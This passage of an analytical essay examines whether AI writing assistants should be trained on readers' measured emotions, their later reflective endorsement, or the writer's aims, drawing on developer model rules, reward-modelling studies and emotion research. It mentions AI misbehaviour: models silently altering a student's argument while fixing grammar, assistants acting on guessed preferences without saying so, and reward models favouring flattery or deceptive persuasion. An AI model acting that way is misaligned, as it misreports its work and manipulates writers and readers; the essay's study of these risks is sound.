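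The evidence that reflection improved anyone's experience is much weaker. "Time well spent" is the measure closest to reflective endorsement, and a study of fifteen people could easily miss a real difference in it. The feeds matched better largely because of automation, since Compass ran an average of 21.5 background simulations per person, against 5.9 in the other group. Short questions during use get answers, but the answers tend to be about what is on the screen. People mainly used the prompts to name topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and seldom to comment on habits such as compulsive viewing.

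### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Two leading AI developers already use the idea of endorsement in their rules for their models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude. They hope people will return to Claude as they would to a "trusted friend", because it does them good and not out of compulsion, and they note that products built to hold attention can fail people in the long run. They accept the kinds of dependence that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as relying on Claude to write code when the person doesn't want to learn programming.

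OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its rules under five values, including human agency and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's passage on reflection. According to that passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" wastes its abilities where people need them most, so it should also consider how the user might respond with more information or more time to think. In the Spec's example, someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

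Anthropic and OpenAI both reject immediate approval as the sole standard, but they use reflection differently. Under Anthropic's sentence, a person's reliance is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Under OpenAI's passage, what the user would endorse on reflection is a reason for the assistant to speak up, but the user still decides. OpenAI's caution matters for training because a reward model built on endorsements produces a guess about what the user would endorse. An assistant that used this guess to soften a fundraiser's letter without mentioning it would break OpenAI's rule, even if the guess was right.

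These passages are also about the user, who in this case is the writer. The angry email passage, for example, covers the sender's regret but not how the recipient will feel. Readers get some protection elsewhere. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider the interests of people it is not working for, for instance by being honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's value of care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. But neither passage on reflection addresses whether the person who opens the hospice letter would endorse its effect on them. Both companies also have rules on manipulation, which apply more directly to readers.

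### A protocol for a writing assistant

A developer who wants to collect readers' endorsements could combine these ideas as follows, using the hospice letter as the test case.

The developer should ask readers like those the letter will reach, such as past donors who have agreed to take part. The fundraiser's opinion can't replace theirs, since a fundraiser may be delighted with draft B. Each reader should first see only one draft, chosen at random. The developer should also follow up with those who gave nothing or stopped halfway, or the results will mostly reflect people who liked the letter.

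Readers should report how strongly the letter moved them right after reading it. About a week later, the developer should send them the main question directly, since the Compass study suggests that few will go looking for it. Readers should answer this question once before the disclosure and again after it. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether they changed their minds because time had passed or because of what they learned. No experiment has established that a week is the right interval, and a novel may need longer.

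Readers should learn from the disclosure which facts are true, what the sender wanted from them, which devices the letter used to get it, and that an AI helped. Readers of every draft should learn about the AI, because the AI label alone lowered ratings in the experiment with the story in Jason Brown's style, and telling only some readers would distort the comparison. Readers of fiction already know that the widower is made up, so the disclosure should cover what they could not have guessed, for instance that the story closely follows the bereavement of a real person who never agreed to it.

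A person should write the disclosure, working from the facts that the writer supplied. If the assistant wrote it, training could reward flattering disclosures as much as better letters. For draft B it might read:

> The patient's story in this letter is true, but the young daughter and the midnight deadline were invented to make you feel that you had to give at once. An AI assistant helped write the letter. Below is the same appeal without those two details. Knowing this, are you content with how the letter moved you?

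Readers can answer yes, no, not sure, or that the letter did not move them. They then explain their answer and pick the version they would rather have received. This choice is Kanwal and Tran's test of a readily available revision.

The last of the four answers is meant to detect bland writing. Suppose a hundred people read each of three letters. Draft A moves 60 of them, and 54 of those are content to have been moved. Draft B moves 80, of whom 24 are content. A dull third letter moves ten, and all ten are content. If the developer calculates the share of content readers only among those who were moved, the dull letter scores highest with 100%, ahead of draft A with 90%. As a share of everyone who read each letter, draft A leads with 54%, followed by draft B with 24% and the dull letter with 10%.

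Defenders of measured emotion distrust readers' opinions partly because readers lose nothing by giving them. The developer can put money at stake by giving each reader a small sum at the start, to keep or donate, and offering to return any donation after the disclosure. Some people will take the money back whichever letter they read, so the relevant measure is how many more do so after draft B than after draft A.

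## Combining the signals, or following the writer

A developer could combine measured emotion and reflective endorsement, using readers' reactions to find which parts of a text had an effect and their later judgement to decide whether the effect was good. Alternatively, the developer could build an assistant that helps writers produce whatever effect they want, instead of optimizing for readers.

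### Dividing one score among many moments

Suppose a reader rates the hospice letter 40 out of 100 a week after reading it. That score doesn't show which of the letter's thirty sentences to change. A skin conductance trace shows where the reader reacted, but not whether they approved. With both, a developer might work out whether each sentence raised or lowered the score.

The best evidence for this approach comes from chatbots. *Global Reward to Local Rewards* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces GELI, a method that combines one score for a whole conversation ("global explicit" feedback) with the listener's facial expressions at each moment ("local implicit" feedback). It used recordings of 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes and 159 turns. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall.

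GELI trains a reward model to read the transcript and give each turn *t* a number, *r*. These numbers should add up to the listener's end score, *R*. The first loss measures how far they miss it, averaged over conversations:

$$L_{GE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R - \sum_t r_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Each number should also match the listener's face. Software classified the listener's expression, and *f* is 1 if they looked happy and 0 if they did not. The second loss measures the mismatch, averaged over turns:

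$$L_{LI} = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_t - r_t)^2\big]$$

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the end score counts relative to the face:

$$L_{GELI} = \lambda L_{GE} + (1-\lambda) L_{LI}$$

If a listener gives 75 points to a conversation of 160 turns, the average turn is worth about 0.47 points. A happy face raises a turn's share above that average, and any other expression lowers it. Once trained, the reward model needs only text, so the researchers could use it to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta, without filming anyone else.

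They then showed crowd workers excerpts from conversations, each followed by replies from several systems, and asked which replies met eight criteria. The table gives the percentage of replies that did.

| Criterion | Llama 2 before this training | Trained on end score alone | Trained on faces alone | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates an emotional connection | 31 | 21 | 23 | 40 |
| Likely to make the listener feel positive | 27 | 16 | 25 | 44 |
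| Understands the social situation | 26 | 18 | 31 | 35 |
| Does not put the rater off talking again | 26 | 18 | 29 | 37 |
| Interesting | 24 | 18 | 19 | 38 |
| Rater would use the chatbot again | 28 | 11 | 26 | 42 |
| Specific to what the person said | 77 | 69 | 68 | 80 |
| Makes sense | 80 | 69 | 90 | 81 |

Training on faces alone made the chatbot worse on five of the eight measures, although two of those drops were of two points or less, and the researchers count only three declines in their discussion. Training on the end score alone made it worse on all eight. The chatbot trained on both signals beat every other system on six measures and roughly matched the original model on the other two. In a second test, with conversations written by an older language model, training on either signal alone lowered all eight ratings, while training on both raised seven.

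The researchers found that with the end score alone, the reward model gave nearly every turn the same number, so the chatbot learned little about what to say. Adding facial expressions made the numbers vary between turns, while the end score constrained their total.

These results are weaker than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues trained each chatbot only once, so another run might rank them differently. Pairs of raters agreed 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for random yes-or-no answers. The combined reward model's predictions of a conversation's end score were typically off by 13 points, compared with 16 for always guessing the average. The raters also read transcripts instead of talking to the chatbot, and they gave the real person's reply lower marks than Llama 2's on six of the eight measures. Transcribed speech is full of "uh huh", so the raters may have rewarded tidy prose.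 That preference would matter less for a writing assistant than for a conversation partner.

The most serious limit for reflective endorsement is that GELI's end score records only how positive people remembered feeling. They gave the score straight after the conversation and were told nothing new about how the other person had produced that feeling. GELI therefore combines two measures of emotion, one from the face and one from memory, and a skilled flatterer could do well on both.

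### Letting reactions place the credit

GELI's formula would also cause trouble with the hospice letter, even if the end score were a proper endorsement. Suppose a donor learns that the daughter in draft B was invented and scores the letter zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, consider only two of its sentences: a true one that drew no reaction, and the false one about the daughter, which drew a strong reaction. The developer counts these reactions as 0 and 1. With equal weight on the two losses, the best-fitting numbers are −0.4 for the true sentence and 0.6 for the false one. They add up to 0.2, close to the donor's zero, but the true sentence gets the negative number even though the donor objected to the false one. The false sentence stays one point ahead whatever score the donor gives. Data from many letters with and without the daughter would correct some of this, but the reaction would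 still raise the false sentence's number.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a follow-up to GELI, avoids the problem by not rewarding reactions directly. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the transcript, the end score and written descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze, nods and expressions, and divides the score among the turns. A turn's share can be negative, but the prompt requires the shares to add up to the end score. In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the other person had finished college. o3-mini gave the question a neutral or slightly positive share when it had only the words, but a negative one when it also had the listener's reactions, perhaps because the listener looked uncomfortable.

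In ratings of new excerpts from the same recordings, the reactions made little difference. The versions with and without them scored within four points of each other on all nine measures (the original eight plus fluency). Training on faces alone lowered all nine on these excerpts but raised eight of them on excerpts from emotional-support conversations.

Replies optimized for good feelings also made sense less often in the emotional-support test. The version with reactions raised the share of replies likely to make the person feel positive from 17% to 36%, but the share that made sense fell from 92% to 77%. That share still fell to 83% without reactions, so pursuing a pleasant end score was probably part of the cause. This study also relied on a single training run and the same question about positive feelings.

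A developer could replace that question with the endorsement protocol's question, which asks readers whether they are content with how the letter moved them. Neither study tried this. The difficulty is that readers may object to something they barely noticed. If the letter falsely claims that 95% of donations reach patients, few readers will react much to the number, though it may be what donors resent most when they learn the truth. A system that used reactions to identify what readers objected to would probably pick a different part of the letter.

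For a one-page letter, the developer can ask readers which sentence they object to. This is cheaper than using a sensor and more likely to be right. But few people could say which moments in a 160-turn conversation or a whole novel shaped their verdict. In those cases, measured reactions are more useful because they can help the developer choose which passages to ask about.

### The writer's authority

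All of these methods let readers set the target. But a writer might want the widower story to leave readers unmoved until the last page, or to make them dislike the widower. An alternative is to let the writer decide what readers should feel and have the assistant help achieve it. Writers could still test drafts on readers wearing sensors, but the developer would not train the assistant on the results.

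Assistants often fail to follow the writer even without such training. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and three language models revised 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback. The students typically changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5%. The models used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models could change the argument. One student had written that America might not be ready for these cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After the grammar edit, the essay said the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

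Asking a model for restraint helps only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) had three leading models improve 300 personal narratives, and emotional words became 14% more frequent. An instruction to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone made the changes about a third smaller overall and cut the effect on emotional words by roughly 55%. The rewrites still added phrases such as "looking back" and removed words such as "because". If the widower narrated his own story, edits like these could make him sound as if he had already learned something from clearing the cupboard while he was still doing it.

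The case for following the writer starts with artistic freedom. Novelists don't need readers' permission to disturb them, and a reader who dislikes a book can close it. An assistant trained on readers' approval would push every draft toward the average test reader's taste, including drafts meant for a few people with unusual tastes. The essay experiment suggests what could happen, since the models' revisions moved the essays in much the same direction, while the students' own revisions varied. Over a billion people use these systems, so a shared preference about how readers should feel could narrow what gets written far more than any single editor could.

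Some admired books would also have failed both tests. When Kate Chopin published *The Awakening* in 1899, many reviewers condemned its story of a wife and mother who seeks a life of her own. The novel was largely forgotten until the 1960s and is now a standard text in American literature courses. Thomas Hardy gave up writing novels after the hostile reception of *Jude the Obscure* (1895), which a bishop claimed to have thrown on the fire. Sensors might have recorded strong emotion in the bishop, but asking him again a week later would not have changed his judgment. Neither would a disclosure, since he objected to what the book openly said.

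These examples support the writer less than they seem to, because people remember the hated books that later readers loved and forget the many that deserved their reception. The main reason to think the bishop was wrong about *Jude* is that later readers endorsed it. So the examples show that a week can be too short and a sample of readers too narrow. A defender of the writer can fairly answer that nobody can wait sixty years to train an assistant, and that only the writer can judge an unusual book while it is being written.

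Another argument treats the assistant as a tool, like a word processor. The writer decides whether a story ends unhappily and takes the blame for publishing a cruel book. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" for users and developers, and aimed to give them as much freedom as was safe. It banned extreme gore by default but allowed it in artistic contexts where appropriate.

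A developer who chooses to follow the writer still has to decide what to measure. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without it found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. An assistant trained on writers' satisfaction could therefore keep replacing their voices. A developer who takes this view should ask writers what effect they want before showing them a draft, and later ask whether the text achieved it and still sounds like them.

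### Readers who gave no instructions

The main objection is that a writer's authority over a text does not extend to the people it affects. The fundraiser chose the assistant, told it what to do and can reject its drafts. The person who opens the hospice letter had no such say and may not know that an AI helped to write it. If draft B persuades them to give fifty pounds by describing an invented child, the fundraiser's consent doesn't make up for the reader's lack of it.

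Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Under their rules, Claude does not lie when it writes a persuasive essay on request, because Claude and the user both know that the essay need not express Claude's views. But they also don't want Claude to produce deceptive or harmful texts. Draft B would be objectionable because of what it does to donors, even though Claude never deceived the fundraiser.

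The 2025 *Model Spec* also limited the writer's control, though mainly for politics. It required the assistant to refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. That rule would not have covered a letter that exploited them to get a donation. Other rules barred help with illegal conduct, but OpenAI left scams mainly to its usage policies, reasoning that the harm depends on how people use a text after the model writes it.

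That dependence on use explains much of the difference between the story and the letter. Readers of the widower story chose to read it, know that the widower is made up, and can stop at any time, so the writer should have almost complete authority over what they feel, including feelings they'd rather not have. The hospice letter arrives uninvited, presents its facts as true and asks for money. The fundraiser can still decide which patient to write about, how sad the letter should be and whether it ends in hope, but has no authority to invent the daughter or the deadline. A memoir falls between the two, because people choose to read it but an invented daughter would still deceive them.

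The same words can also be acceptable in one place and wrong in another. Draft B could appear in full in a novel about a crooked charity without deceiving anyone. A reward model that takes only the text as input can't distinguish this use from a real fundraising letter, so the assistant also needs to know where the text will be used. It usually has to rely on the writer for this, and a dishonest fundraiser can say that the letter is for a novel.

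## What faces and bodies reveal, and whether stronger reactions mean better writing

Training an assistant on measured emotion makes sense only if software can detect a reader's feelings from their face or body, and if the texts that make readers feel more are better. Either could be true without the other, so even a sensor that detected grief perfectly would not show whether the widower story was well written.

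### From a scowl to a feeling

When a volunteer scowls at the hospice letter and a developer logs this as anger, the developer is inferring a cause from its effect. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for such inferences about anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They judged it by three criteria, which for anger come to this:

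- Reliability: angry people usually scowl.
- Specificity: people who aren't angry rarely scowl.
- Generalizability: both of these hold across studies, situations and cultures.

A sound inference also needs validity, meaning independent evidence that the person was angry. Researchers almost never have such evidence. They usually ask people what they feel, or assume that a situation would anger most people.

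In the largest meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues review, which pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average. The rates for single emotions ran from 11% to 35%. The review adopts a convention that treats a rate of 20–39% as weak evidence of reliability or specificity, 40–69% as moderate and 70–90% as strong. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

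These rates are mostly better than chance, so faces do provide some information. How much depends on specificity, and most studies don't report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. Suppose that one in ten readers of draft B is angry, that a quarter of the angry readers scowl, and that a tenth of the others scowl too because they are concentrating. The chance that a scowling reader is angry is then

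$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.10}{0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.90} \approx 0.22$$

The scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 22%, but a developer who labels every scowl as anger will still be wrong 78% of the time.

Under ideal laboratory conditions, software already agrees with human experts more than 90% of the time about which facial muscles have moved. The uncertainty lies in inferring feelings from those movements, and better cameras would not remove it.

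Being around other people also affects facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 fighters in one study and 25 of 119 in the other gave the smile that wrinkles the eyes, which many people take as a sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. People mostly read alone, so a reader may love a page without smiling.

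Actors ought to be an easier case, since they want others to understand what they are portraying. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to written scenarios, such as one in which a biker walks out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers had 839 people rate the scenarios for thirteen emotions, and three experts coded the actors' facial movements. The actors made the expected faces with even moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. However, still photographs leave out movement, and a good actor may avoid the obvious expression.

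The training data for emotion software may add to the problem. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that researchers have traditionally used posed faces. In Barrett and colleagues' comparison, people came much closer to the textbook expression when they posed an emotion than when they felt it. Software trained on posed faces may therefore learn what people think anger looks like and miss it in a reader who is actually angry.

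There is also little evidence from outside cities and rich countries. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in small, remote societies. When other researchers showed Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear, the islanders took it as a sign of threat.

### What averaging and context can add

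Defenders of facial coding reasonably reply that one person's face on one occasion is the wrong test. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examined reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. People reported at least 21 kinds of emotional experience. Individuals varied a great deal, and many expressions were subtler in Japan. But by combining the facial reactions to each video, the researchers could predict people's average feelings about it very accurately.

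That helps the case for measured emotion, because a developer needs to know how a passage affects readers in general, not how one reader feels. Suppose that a single reader's face correlates at *ρ* with the feeling a passage typically produces, and that different readers' errors are independent. The average over *n* readers then correlates with that feeling at

$$\rho_n = \sqrt{\frac{n\rho^2}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}}$$

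In the meta-analysis of 76 studies, the average correlation between the intensity of a facial expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. If *ρ* is 0.31, the correlation rises to 0.82 with twenty readers and 0.96 with a hundred, so a signal that is nearly useless for one person can be very good for a large group.

The calculation fails when the same error affects every reader's measurement. If a tangled sentence in the hospice letter makes everyone scowl with effort, testing a hundred readers will only make the developer more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the sentence caused anger. An average can also obscure differences between readers. If half the readers of draft B pity the patient and half are furious with the charity, the average describes neither group.

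Context might correct some of these errors. *Context Reconsidered* includes Barrett's best-known example, a close-up of a woman's face that viewers misread until they learn that she is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Le Mau and colleagues also found that people judged the actors' faces differently when they could read the scenarios. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two other psychologists replied to Barrett and colleagues by proposing that researchers measure voice, posture and head movements along with the face.

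So a model that combines several signals with information about the situation should do better than one that uses only a face. But for a reader, most of the situation is the text itself. If the patient dies in the fourth paragraph, a model can predict sadness from the text without any sensor, and it would predict the same for a bored reader. Sensors should therefore be judged by whether they improve on predictions from the text alone. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* found that listeners' recorded reactions added little to the transcript.

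More powerful machine learning models have not resolved the century-old dispute over how people form and express emotions. INDIA New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (2026) reports on an analysis of why they haven't, by Barrett's group at Northeastern University, published on 30 November.

### Does each emotion have a bodily fingerprint?

Sweat, heart rate and pupil size, all controlled by the autonomic nervous system, might identify emotions that faces do not. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this idea the "fingerprints hypothesis". It holds that each emotion has a pattern of autonomic activity consistent and distinctive enough to identify it.

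Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested the hypothesis in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies. Emotions did produce bodily changes, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another and varied widely within each emotion. Barrett co-wrote both this paper and the study of actors, so much of the sceptical evidence comes from one research group.

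An earlier review, Kreibig's survey of 134 studies, gives more favourable results. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites it as showing that, in most experiments, anger sped up the heart, made its rhythm less variable and raised diastolic blood pressure. The two reviews are compatible, because Kreibig's finding is about how anger differs from a neutral state, and fear can make the heart race too.

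*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* offers some further evidence that different emotions have distinct bodily patterns. The researchers showed people short clips chosen to evoke five emotions, then looked for recurring bodily states without using information about which clip was playing. Some states still appeared more often with certain emotions. But the participants were healthy older adults, and they all saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself may explain part of the result.

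Researchers don't agree on which dimension of emotion each signal reflects. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* groups heart rate with facial activity as a sign of valence, whereas Bell and colleagues treat a faster heart rate as a sign of arousal.

A developer can therefore be more confident that readers reacted to a sentence than about which emotion they felt. For the hospice letter, the developer needs to know the emotion, because pity for the patient and outrage at the charity are opposite responses to the letter.

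### Listening to stories and poems

Most of this research used films, pictures or staged situations. Written stories also produce measurable reactions, although researchers often play them as audio, which keeps participants at the same pace.

In *Fluctuation in Pupil Size and Spontaneous Blinks Reflect Story Transportation*, 39 people listened to 28 excerpts from Stephen King, 12 of them horror and the rest neutral. A computer voice read the excerpts so that an actor's delivery could not add to the fear. The listeners moved a pointer to show how aroused they felt. They gave higher ratings and had larger pupils during the horror excerpts. People who felt more absorbed in an excerpt blinked less, even when it was neutral, so blinking may be a better sign of absorption than of emotion.

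It is easy to tell a murder from a chat about the weather, however, and a writer is more likely to want to know which of two tense paragraphs is tenser. The same paper describes an experiment by Riese and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. One group continuously rated the suspense in sections of two German classics, Theodor Storm's *The Rider on the White Horse* and Theodor Fontane's *Effi Briest*, while another group listened to the sections as an eye tracker measured their pupils. Towards the end of the sections, suspense and pupil size correlated at 0.25 for Storm and 0.21 for Fontane. Squaring these correlations shows that only about 6% and 4% of the variation in pupil size went with suspense. If people were reading instead of listening, the brightness of the page or screen would add further noise.

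Goosebumps are a more promising signal because few people can produce them at will, and they tend to occur at moments people enjoy. In *Effects of Aesthetic Chills on a Cardiac Signature of Emotionality*, Sumpf, Jentschke and Koelsch (2015) filmed the forearms of 58 people who often got chills from music or films. Each person brought two pieces of music and a film scene. Heart rates rose when goosebumps appeared. On seven-point scales, people rated works that gave them chills higher than works that did not, both for intensity (5.4 versus 3.1) and for pleasantness (5.5 versus 3.9). They also felt both happier and sadder during the works that gave them chills.

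Poetry has similar effects. In *The Emotional Power of Poetry*, Wassiliwizky, Koelsch and colleagues (2017) recorded 27 people as they listened to poems. All of them reported chills, and about 40% had visible goosebumps. The chills tended to come near the ends of lines, stanzas and whole poems, a pattern writers could use. But the listeners' frown muscles also became more active during chills, at the height of their pleasure. An assistant trained to avoid frowns would learn to cut the lines these listeners enjoyed most.

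A developer could look for goosebumps instead, but few ordinary drafts, and probably no appeal letters, would produce enough of them to train on. More than half of the poetry listeners never had any, and Sumpf and colleagues had to recruit people who were prone to chills and ask them to bring their own favourites.

### Intensity and literary quality

Even if sensors could identify every emotion correctly, an assistant should pursue stronger emotion only if it meant better writing. The goosebumps experiment gives a reason to doubt that it does. Sumpf and colleagues used each person's favourite pieces as comparison pieces for someone else, and took their control recordings from people who had no chills during the same piece. The same music could give one listener goosebumps and leave another unmoved. Since the strength of the reaction depended on the person as well as the work, it can't be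 a direct measure of the work's quality.

The same listener can also respond differently to a story's emotional intensity and its style. In *Aesthetic appraisals of literary style and emotional intensity in narrative engagement*, Hartung, Wang and colleagues (2021) used brain scans of 52 people who had listened to two gloomy, suspenseful literary stories. A new group of 27 people rated the emotional intensity of the text word by word, and another 27 marked which words were "stylistically remarkable" or well written. The researchers looked for brain activity in the original listeners that rose or fell with each set of ratings.

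The two sets of ratings corresponded to different patterns of brain activity. During stylistically remarkable passages, activity rose in regions on the left side of the brain that help combine meanings. During intense passages, no region became more active, but activity fell in a network that helps control attention. Intensity ratings changed gradually with the plot, peaking at the beginning, middle and end, while high style ratings tended to fall on single words and short phrases.

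This suggests that an assistant trained on a record of intensity would learn more about plot than about prose. It might learn to put a shock in the middle of the widower story without learning to write a better sentence. Style and intensity may still be compatible, since a fine phrase early in a story may well make its ending more powerful.

Hartung and colleagues also note that being moved is emotionally intense but low in arousal. This is a problem for using skin conductance as the training signal, because skin conductance tracks arousal. A reader who finishes the widower story quietly moved could show a smaller response than one startled by a slamming door in the second paragraph.

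Physical reactions to a text can also differ with the reader's expertise. In *NeuroDante*, Cartocci, Rossi and colleagues (2021) played passages from Dante's *Divine Comedy* to 23 literature students and 24 students of other subjects at a university in Rome. The students of other subjects had higher skin conductance, while the literature students showed more of the brain activity that the researchers use as an index of mental effort. These differences were not constant. In one comparison of short segments, they appeared only in the first ten seconds of the passage from *Paradise*.

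One could conclude that expert readers respond with thought, which sweat measurements miss. Tolstoy would have concluded instead that education had dulled the experts' feelings. We can't tell from the experiment which view is right, because it doesn't establish whose response to Dante is the better guide. But it does mean that the choice of test readers affects what the assistant learns. If a developer recruits people who seldom read poetry, their strong reactions will count for more than the quieter ones of people who know it well.

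Gaze has the same problem. Hartung and colleagues cite an experiment in which frequent readers of literature sped up at striking language, while infrequent readers tended to slow down and look back. Slowing down was associated with greater appreciation of the work.

### Wanting to read on

Arousal may also help stories hold people's interest. In *Modeling Story Expectations*, Fong, Gui and Yang (2026) gave 263 people the first two chapters of two short stories. The second chapters came in four versions, positive or negative in tone and high or low in energy. After each chapter, readers rated it and estimated how pleasant and energetic the next one would be. After the second chapter, they could read a third or stop.

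Readers who expected more arousal were more likely to read the third chapter, by about 7.5 percentage points for each additional point on the five-point scale. How pleasant or unpleasant they expected the emotions to be made no significant difference. Once the researchers took expectations into account, the arousal of the chapter people had just read no longer predicted whether they would continue.

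The researchers then studied 8,399 chapters from 937 books on a website where people post fiction in instalments. They had a language model write fifty possible continuations of each chapter and averaged the emotion in them to estimate what readers would expect next. Chapters that led readers to expect less arousal, and more negative events, had higher rates of comments and of votes, which readers use to show support for a writer.

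Thus, when expected arousal was higher, readers were more likely to read on in the survey, but votes on the website were lower. The comparison is loose because the survey used specially generated stories, while the website's readers chose their own books. Neither part of the research isolates the effect of arousal from whatever accompanies it. In the survey, for instance, the link between expected arousal and interest changed when the researchers also accounted for cliffhangers and curiosity. The effects on the website were also small, as adding expected emotion to the model raised the share of variation in voting that it explained from 10.8% to 11.5%.

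Still, rewarding an assistant for getting people to read the next chapter could push its writing in the opposite direction from rewarding it for votes. Whether people read on is a doubtful guide to quality anyway, because the decision to continue may come from the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

The evidence so far concerns emotion that people or a language model judged to be present or expected in the text, not readers' measured bodily reactions. *Looking at Aesthetic Emotions in Advertising Research Through a Psychophysiological Perspective* (Lajante, Droulers and colleagues, 2020) measured viewers' bodily reactions to three television commercials and compared them with what the viewers thought of the commercials. This small study included 51 young adults, five of whom were later excluded. The table shows how strongly each measure predicted people's attitude to a commercial,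 on a scale where 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Strength of prediction | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 0.05 | No |
| Activity of the smile muscle | 0.28 | Yes |
| Activity of the frown muscle | −0.14 | No |
| Arousal, as people reported it | 0.10 | No |
| Pleasure, as people reported it | 0.54 | Yes |

Together, the two facial measures explained 9% of the variation in attitudes toward the commercials, and the two self-reports explained 28%. Skin conductance, which measures sweating, explained none.

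Part of the advantage of self-reports may come from people who tick a high number for pleasure and then, out of habit, tick another for attitude. The commercials were also cheerful and hardly aroused anybody. Viewers rated their own arousal at 1.8 out of 5 on average, so there was little for skin conductance to detect. Lajante and colleagues suggest repeating the study with advertisements for causes. An appeal like draft B would produce more arousal, but arousal still would not measure approval.

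### Headlines and feeds

Websites have run much larger experiments on selecting content by the reactions it gets. These experiments measure clicks and other engagement, not physiology, but they show how selecting for a quick reaction can change what people read.

*Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed headlines from Upworthy, an American site known for stories designed to spread on social media. Upworthy's editors used to write several headlines for the same story, show them to visitors at random, and keep the one that drew the most clicks. The data covered 22,743 of these experiments, with about 105,000 versions of stories and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

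This is a relative increase on a click rate of only about 1.5%, so an extra negative word would bring roughly 35 more clicks for every 100,000 people who saw the headline. No single reader would notice the difference, but a system that always chose the headline with the most clicks would tend to favour negative wording across thousands of headlines, even though the stories stayed the same.

Words connected with sadness, a low-arousal emotion, increased clicking, while words connected with fear, a high-arousal one, reduced it, so more arousal did not always bring more clicks. The researchers also had no record of whether people were glad they had clicked. A sad headline may have accurately described a sad story.

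In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people what they wanted instead of inferring it from their past clicks. In February 2023 they collected tweets from the feeds of about 800 Twitter users. Twitter's algorithm had picked some of these tweets for each user, largely by predicting likes, replies and other engagement. The rest were the newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated tweets of both kinds.

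Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the newest. The algorithm's selection also left users feeling worse about their political opponents. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets.

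Engagement therefore matched what people wanted reasonably well in general, but poorly where anger could drive the response. Similarly, a strong reaction is better evidence for the widower story than for the hospice letter.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly see views from their own side. Users stated their preferences with the tweets still in front of them, so their answers were first opinions.

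## Whether readers' later judgements can be trusted

Training on reflective endorsement assumes that readers can later tell a developer what they think of a text and why. Psychologists have shown that people will sincerely defend choices they never made, which casts doubt on whether readers can do either.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

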